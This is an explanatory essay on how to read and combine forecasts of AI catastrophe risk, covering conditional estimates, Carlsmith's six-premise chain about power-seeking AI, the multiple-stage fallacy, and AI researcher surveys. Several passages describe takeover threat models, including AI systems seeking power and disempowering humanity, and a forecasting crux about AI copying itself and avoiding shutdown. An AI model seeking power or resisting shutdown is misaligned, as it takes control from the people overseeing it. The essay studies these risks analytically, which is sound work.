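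Parry and colleagues recorded forecasters making this kind of adjustment. Before the results came out, their panel's median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

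The panel also estimated the risk under possible results of a future trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group succeeded against 5% of the internet group, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold gain in laboratory success slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, whereas a test score alone had raised it fivefold in the earlier survey. Different people answered the two surveys, but a test score can hardly be better evidence of danger than a trial in which novices succeed, so the earlier survey's estimate of 1.5% was probably too high for the condition the experts were given.

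Forecasters can start with a condition based on measured help from AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for epidemics started by a lone attacker. Its condition is that a randomised trial shows that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that a panel of experts judges AI's help with planning an attack to be satisfactory. If both hold, Righetti estimates that the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Eleven reviewers' median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6% respectively.

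The models of mid-2025 did not come close to meeting the first part of that condition. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, which used simpler tasks than synthesising influenza, the LLM group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's. o3's test score therefore does not seem to justify raising the estimate all the way to 1.5%, and an estimate closer to the later panel's 0.2% to 0.3% has better support. A good trial with current models could quickly change this conclusion.

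### Slow and rapid AI progress

The condition can also be much broader than a test score. The Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and in May and June 2026 it asked about catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The catastrophe is one in which AI directly causes the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. These are the median expert's forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

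| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | About 12 | 0.9 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The ratio for 2030 is much higher, although the absolute difference is the smallest of the three. Because its denominator is tiny, the 2030 ratio is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the median under slow progress had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the ratio for 2030 would also have been 5.

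The 2030 forecasts are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe how far AI has come by 2030, and the catastrophe would also have to happen by then. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity in 2028 might stop AI research, which would make the rapid scenario less likely to come true. Assuming the rapid scenario would then rule out some of the catastrophes being forecast. This is much less of a problem for the 2050 and 2100 forecasts.

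Each column gives the experts' probability of catastrophe in one scenario, not their overall probability. Calculating the overall probability also requires the probability of each scenario and the risk if progress falls between the two. If that risk is also between the two columns' figures, the overall probability for 2100 is between 2% and 10%.

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability to a "major AI-driven harm event" by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The other death threshold, 10% of the world's population, is more than 800 million people, or about 16 million times as many. The forecasters thought that the smaller event would most often come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

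The two forecasts also give a rough estimate of how likely the larger catastrophe is by 2050 if a harm event of the smaller kind occurs by then. The larger catastrophe would almost certainly include an event of the smaller kind. Under rapid progress, the probability is therefore at most about 5% divided by 62%, or 8%, provided that rapid progress doesn't make the smaller event less likely.

Experts put the chance that the smaller event happens by 2035 at 50%, assuming it happens at all. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it does happen gives a rough overall probability of 31%. Quoting the 50% alone as the chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 would considerably overstate the experts' view.

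### Why a gap between scenarios need not be an effect

In the forecasts for 2050, the risk is four percentage points higher with rapid progress, but this alone doesn't establish that rapid progress causes the difference or that slowing AI down would remove it. Similarly, factories with old wiring may also have old machinery and careless owners, in which case replacing the wiring would prevent only some of the extra fires.

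Here is an invented case in which the speed of AI progress has no effect on the risk at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a reckless race between AI developers. With a race, the probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 5.5%, however fast AI advances, and without one it is 0.5%. Suppose also that progress is rapid in 90% of the futures with a race and in 10% of those without, and slow in the rest. Then 90% of the rapid futures contain a race, and the risk given rapid progress is

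0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 5%

Only 10% of the slow futures contain a race, so the risk given slow progress is

0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%

These numbers exactly match the LEAP medians for 2050. But in this invented world, a government would have to stop developers from being reckless to lower the risk. Slowing AI down while they stayed as reckless as before would not lower it.

The real forecasters believed that speed matters in itself. Optimists and pessimists alike gave a causal explanation, writing that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The Institute claims only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

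The survey also allows a crude check on an alternative explanation, that experts simply imagined the rapid future as more dangerous in general. If so, they should have given other catastrophes a higher probability in that future. Under rapid progress, their median probability for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, they attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If that 30% corresponds to the 2% in the table, the total is nearly 7%, and other causes again account for about 5%. Subtracting and dividing medians gives only rough estimates, but there is no sign that the experts thought rapid progress would raise every kind of risk. This does not rule out a shared cause that affects only AI, such as the race in the example.

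The same doubt applies to the safeguards in the biological survey. The experts' median estimate was 1.25% without assuming the safeguards and 0.4% assuming them. A world with laws on DNA orders probably also has more competent governments and better disease surveillance, which may account for some of the reduction.

Someone who only wants to forecast should raise the estimate if rapid progress arrives, whether the speed is a cause of the danger or only a marker of it. But the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding what to change, and a randomised trial is useful because it can identify a cause. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, chance alone decided who got the LLMs, so neither talent nor motivation could systematically favour one group. However, the trial measured the effect of LLMs on laboratory work, and how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if novices did that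 work better remains a matter of judgement.

### Quotations that lose the condition

People often drop the condition when they repeat a conditional estimate. In September 2026 Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, wrote on X that human extinction in the next few years looked very likely unless governments regulated AI or the laboratories coordinated a slowdown. When asked for a percentage, Williams gave 70% within three years if neither happened, and added that both were still quite possible.

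The Hindi headline of Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* asks whether the human world could end in three years and gives an OpenAI researcher's 70% estimate of the danger without its condition. The article states the condition and stresses that the number depends on it. Sada El-Balad's Arabic report, *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*, quotes the original post with its condition but omits the condition from the sentence that contains the 70%. Anyone who copied only that sentence would spread an unconditional forecast that Williams never made. Wilkins did something similar with Christiano's coin flip.

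Williams did not say how likely the condition is. If there is a 50% chance of neither regulation nor a slowdown, and the risk is otherwise negligible, the unconditional risk is 35%. One person could hold both Williams's 70% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" over a decade by thinking that some regulation or slowdown was about 85% likely and would remove nearly all of the danger. Klainerman (2026) considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated, but mentions both figures in a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, keeping Williams's condition and pointing out that the estimates rest on different assumptions.

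People can also attach a number to the wrong condition. TIME reported that a good result on the virology test would raise the epidemic risk to 1.5%, then wrote that safeguards could bring it back down to 0.4%. But the experts gave the 0.4% for a different scenario, in which half of non-experts can synthesise influenza, and there the risk without assuming safeguards was 1.25%. A reader of the article would naturally but wrongly conclude that safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

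## Estimates built from a chain of conditions

Most catastrophes need several things to happen in turn, and a forecaster can estimate each step instead of guessing at the whole. Suppose the factory insurer wants to know how likely a fire is to spread to a neighbouring building. A factory has a 0.3% chance of a serious fire in a year. The sprinklers fail in 10% of fires, and when they fail, the fire spreads 20% of the time. The probability of all three is 0.3% × 10% × 20%, or 6 in 100,000. In general,

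P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain gives the right answer only if each one assumes that every earlier step has happened. For example, a building's sprinklers might fail in 2% of routine tests but in 10% of real fires, because a fire can cut off their power. An insurer who used the 2% to estimate the chance that a fire starts and the sprinklers fail would understate it fivefold.

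### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain for AI is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He called these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

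| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
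| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the premises. Raising both of the 40% figures to 57% would double the product.

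A chain is easy to update when a step comes true. Someone who thinks developers can already build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so can replace Carlsmith's first two figures with 100%. His other figures then multiply to 9.9%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this method is bound to give estimates that are too low. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, he dismissed Carlsmith's 5% as a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate".

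The standard example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

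The 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015. Silver more likely went wrong in the later stages. If Trump had won the first four, he was evidently a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed, so the last two should have looked easy. Arbital suggests that people change their minds far less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. But the biology experts in the 2025 survey seem to have made the opposite mistake, overstating how much a test result should raise their estimates.

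People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the resulting errors compound in a long chain. Someone who is 95% sure of each of six steps should arrive at 74%, but if they cautiously write down 80% for each, they get 26%. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, Trump collected so many delegates that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

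Yudkowsky concluded that the approach is "a doomed methodology" and that nobody should use it. His targets included Jeff Kaufman, who had used a chain to estimate the chance that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his steps were conditional and that he could see no other route to revival worth including. He accepted that imagining the earlier steps is hard and that such predictions should be taken less seriously as a result. But he argued that working through the steps is still better than guessing the overall probability directly. Businesses, for example, estimate how many potential customers will make a purchase by estimating the share who complete each step, and this works fairly well. The comparison makes AI forecasts look a little more reliable than they are, since a business can count its customers at every step.

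Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy by rewriting his argument with only three premises. He assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps did not distort his estimate, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent.

### What the steps reveal and what a story hides

A chain of conditions does not have to produce a low estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares assigned his own probabilities to the three-premise version of the argument.

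| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Dangerous ones disempower humanity, catastrophically | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | About 5% | 77% | About 17 |

From the totals alone, we would know only that the two men disagree. The steps show that they differ little about whether the technology will arrive and a great deal about what happens after someone deploys a dangerous system. Carlsmith thinks that people may well see smaller failures first, contain them and tighten the rules. Soares thinks that an AI system with good enough reasoning could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. Evidence about how much warning people would get is therefore worth more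 to this debate than another forecast of when APS systems will arrive. (Soares considered even 77% a bit low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.)

Forecasting the outcome directly can also mislead, because a vivid story about how AI takes over can seem more likely with every detail, though each added detail can only make the whole story less probable. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only about a 35% chance. Carlsmith warned that a direct forecast, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how much has to happen. He had some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

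The estimate also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers would have preferred to list what has to go right for humanity to reach safety. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of six steps, whatever the steps are. The risk of catastrophe is 12% if catastrophe requires all six, but 88% if survival does. A forecaster who works through both versions and gets answers this far apart has probably been choosing numbers because they feel comfortable.

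### When the steps rise and fall together

Forecasters are usually unsure about the probabilities themselves. Suppose that a catastrophe needs three steps, and that each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the three are independent of each other, there are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Combinations | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
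| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |

The average risk across the eight combinations is 12.5%. Multiplying the average probability of each step, 50%, gives the same figure. The risk is below 1% in half of the combinations, and most of the average comes from the one combination in which every step is likely.

Now suppose the three probabilities depend on the same unknown fact, so they are equally likely to be all 10% or all 90%. The risk is then either 0.1% or 72.9%, for an average of 36.5%. Each step's probability still averages 50%, but the overall risk is nearly three times the 12.5% found by multiplying those averages.

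Conditioning each step on the earlier ones gives the same 36.5%. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the high probabilities are probably the right ones, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%. A forecaster who uses 50% for all three steps gets 12.5%, and Yudkowsky attributes this mistake to Silver.

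In AI forecasts, many unknown facts affect several steps. For example, a sudden jump in AI abilities would leave people less time both to prevent serious failures and to contain them. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) also considers related steps, using a model in which several layers stand between humanity and doom. It argues that someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should think doom more likely than it first seems, because of how the layers are related.

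### How Bates arrived at 1.6%

The health economist Alex Bates applied this kind of analysis to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay whose headline estimate is 1.6%. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey asked about six steps, mostly adapted from Carlsmith's, between the invention of AGI and a catastrophe caused by AGI out of human control. It assumed that somebody invents AGI and set no deadline. Multiplying the respondents' average answers gives 18.7%.

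Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. One very low answer makes the product small whatever the other answers are, since no probability exceeds 100%.

The ordinary average of the simulated risks was 9.65%. The 1.6% is their geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, we convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability. This gives very low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does. In the three-step example, the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% if the steps are independent and 4.9% if they rise and fall together, while the actual risks are 12.5% and 36.5%.

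Several readers of the essay objected that nobody should bet on a number calculated this way. To see why, imagine 800 planets, 100 for each of the eight combinations in the table. On average, 100 suffer the catastrophe. About 73 of these are among the 100 planets where all three steps are likely, 24 are among the 300 where two are likely, and three are among the remaining 400. An insurer that based its premiums on the 3.2% estimate would expect about 26 claims but receive an average of 100.

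A decision-maker who has to act now needs the ordinary average, even if the risk is probably much lower than that average. The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining forecasts from different people. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the spread than about either average.

The spread matters when the decision-maker can learn more before acting. Suppose that the three-step catastrophe would cost $100 million and that a $5 million precaution would prevent it with certainty. The expected loss without the precaution is $12.5 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But if a study could first reveal the true combination, the decision-maker would buy the precaution only when the risk was 8.1% or 72.9%. This lowers the expected cost from $5 million to about $2.9 million, so the study is worth up to $2.1 million. Bates similarly recommended that funders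 spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

The simulations also treated the steps as independent by combining answers from different people, although a respondent who was optimistic about one step may have been optimistic about others. When a reader raised this, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and found an average risk of about 17.3%. Mixing the answers had therefore cut the average nearly in half (a rough comparison, because some respondents skipped questions), and using the geometric mean cut it by another factor of six. Bates considered the effect of mixing tolerable when the estimates span orders of magnitude. Still, the survey is much better evidence for an average opinion of about 17% than for one of 1.6%, though people who answer surveys about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

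### Checking a chain

Imagining the earlier steps in detail helps test whether an estimate for a late step is truly conditional on them. In Carlsmith's chain, this means picturing a year in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, even though their developers had strong reasons to prevent it. A reader who had accepted 40% for the next step, the disempowerment of humanity, can then reconsider that number. If it now seems too low, the reader was probably thinking of today's world when accepting it.

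An estimate of the total risk has to add the probability of other routes to the product. Carlsmith noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI. One of his reviewers gave a 30% probability that all six premises were true, but a 35% to 40% probability of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

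The easiest way to find correlated errors is to ask which single discovery would change the estimates for several steps. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of the whole chain under each of the discovery's two possible outcomes, and average the results, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the three-step example, this means averaging 0.1% and 72.9% instead of multiplying three averages.

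Lastly, the forecaster should compare the product with a direct estimate of the same event. In the survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%, against 18.7% for the product. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters put the probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises hold at 1%, while their median answers for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%. The product was lower in all three comparisons, as Yudkowsky would expect, but group averages and medians, like those in the epidemic survey, need not be consistent with each other.

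Comparing a chained estimate with a direct one is more informative when both come from the same person. Someone whose chain gives 5% and whose direct estimate is 20% should look for a step whose probability they set too low or a route to catastrophe they left out. If they find neither, they should lower their direct estimate.

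## Asking experts for probabilities and combining their answers

Anyone who builds a chain like Carlsmith's needs a probability for every step, and most people would rather get those from experts than guess. Asking experts for probabilities is called elicitation. The answers depend heavily on which experts researchers ask and how they word the question.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in 2023. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied. After removing people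 it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

The main risk question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest survey the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, so the most worried quarter of respondents answered 25% or more. Suppose the four quarters of the sample, from least to most worried, averaged 0.5%, 5%, 15% and 52%. The overall mean would be about 18%, and the most worried quarter would account for nearly three-quarters of it. The median would stay at 10% even if everyone in that quarter had answered 100%.

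The doubling of the median overstates how much respondents' views changed. People tend to give round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The mean, which uses every answer, rose by only two percentage points.

AI Impacts also randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the question, according to its *FAQ*. The first is the general version above, the second adds "within the next 100 years", and the third names human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause. In 2023 the medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, respectively. The third version had the highest median even though it describes a narrower event than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people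 answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and round numbers may again exaggerate the gap. But the result fits the conjunction fallacy, since naming a cause can make a disaster easier to imagine.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

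Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may be unusually worried about AI. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the median of 5% in its 2023 results. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. This is fairly good evidence that the overall median was not produced by strongly worried respondents.

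The 2024 median of 10% is less reliable. If researchers who would say 10% or more were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 41% instead of 51%, and the true median would be below 10%. Other biases could have the opposite effect. For example, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues.

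Self-selected respondents can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard answered a version of the same question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and had people choose from ranges, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference from the researchers' 5% came from the audience and how much from the question's wording and format.

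### Answering in percent or as "1 in X"

In its report on a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how the answer format affected estimates from members of the public. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave probabilities in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, this group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given without this prompt. A change that large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

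The test does not show which format gives the better answer. Percentages may lead people to think in whole numbers, with 1% as the smallest risk that comes to mind. But the second format also came with examples, and someone may choose a number near 1 in 300,000 simply because they have just read about lightning. The test changed the examples and the scale together, so it cannot separate their effects.

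When a survey asks for percentages, it is safest to read an answer of 1% as "very unlikely", without assuming that the respondent could tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000. The 5% is harder to dismiss as rounding. AI Impacts argues that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, and that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than other respondents. These are good arguments, but some respondents may still use 5% as a conventional way of saying "small but worth worrying about".

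If some respondents who answered 1% actually believe the probability is much lower, this hardly affects the survey's mean or median. A quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 1% or less. Replacing all of their answers with zero would lower the mean by at most a quarter of a percentage point and leave the median unchanged. But the difference between 1% and a much lower probability would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to know what this sceptical quarter believes.

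An interviewer can test what a respondent means by a probability by asking for comparisons. Suppose someone says there is a 1% chance that AI will end humanity, but also says this is less likely than a given person being killed by lightning. The two answers are incompatible, because the risk from lightning is far below 1%. The interviewer should show the respondent both answers and let them choose between them.

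### What the experts are estimating

"Catastrophe" can mean very different things in different surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030.

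In the Delphi study, catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, and LEAP used the same sum to define only a "major AI-driven harm event". A wave of AI-enabled fraud could meet the Delphi definition without killing anyone, so the study's 10% is not comparable to a 10% chance of extinction.

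Adding the 18 probabilities also doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Their sum would be more than 180%, and one disaster could count under several headings, for example as both a cyberattack and a failure caused by dangerous AI capabilities. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If all 18 always happened together, it would be 10%.

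Asking experts what worries them most is different from asking how severe or likely a risk is. When the Delphi panel chose their top three concerns, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. One reason may be that experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose concerns from the whole list. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the 10% median, because a person can take a small chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about something more likely.

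Even the people running a survey can misstate what it measured, as happened with LEAP's first results. The panel's experts predicted, on average, that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid-progress scenario best matched the state of AI. The Institute first reported this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. It corrected the wording after criticism, and a commenter under *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives much of the credit to the user titotal.

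Suppose one forecaster is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both predict an average share of 23%, but the first gives no chance to a future that most panellists would call rapid, while the second gives it a 23% chance.

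### Experts and superforecasters

In the Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the main threats to humanity this century and were rewarded for sharing persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much about AI. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. IDM gives the tournament's figure as near 3%, which omits the superforecasters' estimate.

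Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This result favours the experts on how fast AI would advance, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, because people who agree that powerful AI is coming can still disagree about what it will do.

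*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project run in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, read, made forecasts and argued. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. But the median concerned participant initially gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.10%.

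The concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. This small convergence was partly due to events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Lack of effort probably does not explain the remaining gap, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

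The organisers chose people who disagreed, so these figures don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. They also defined the event narrowly, as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably but permanently under AI control would not count, though it might well count as "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts survey.

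Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in human well-being, the median was 40% for the concerned participants and 30% for the sceptics. The groups also used different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

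### Questions that could change people's minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events, usually by 2030, that would substantially change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if an organisation found this, and the concerned group would worry less if none did. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

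McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find more informative questions. They asked 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk, for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked each person which events would change that probability, counting only events the person considered at least 10% likely. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

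A question's value as a crux depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change someone's view. An event that would transform someone's view is of little use if it will almost certainly never happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 25% and the probability of some reassuring event at 20%. Their estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Even so, the question is only about 5% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

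Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Even so, the best question overall, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored only 6.3% of the maximum. The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the experts cared more about whether alignment was working. There were only eight superforecasters, so a larger panel could easily produce a different ranking, but the difference between the two groups suggests that no single piece of evidence is likely to settle the dispute.

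### Why 241 models are not 241 opinions

Researchers can also put these questions to language models, whose answers vary much less than people's. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models the general question from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023.

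The agreement adds little to the evidence for 10%. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which may well include the survey question and its published results. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources. An analyst who averaged the models' estimates with the surveys would therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

Shared errors severely limit what averaging can achieve. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

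n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 241 estimates and a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the effective number of independent estimates is almost exactly 2. With a correlation of 0.1, it is still below 10. Adding another thousand models would barely change either number.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as simple copying. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities, but says that the data do not show this. Price is only a rough guide to capability, and newer models, which should also be more capable on the whole, did not give higher estimates.

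Experts' estimates are not independent, because AI researchers read many of the same arguments and hear each other's numbers. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its members' peers would change their minds. The 1,580 responses to the AI Impacts survey are good evidence of what those researchers think, but they provide far less information about the risk than 1,580 independent estimates would.

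### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The table shows the results of three pooling rules and how each result changes when one expert gives a different answer. Bates used one of these rules, the geometric mean of odds, for his 1.6%.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.2% | 5% | 3.7% |
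| Lowest is one in a million | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Middle is 9% | 16.0% | 9% | 4.2% |
| Highest is 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

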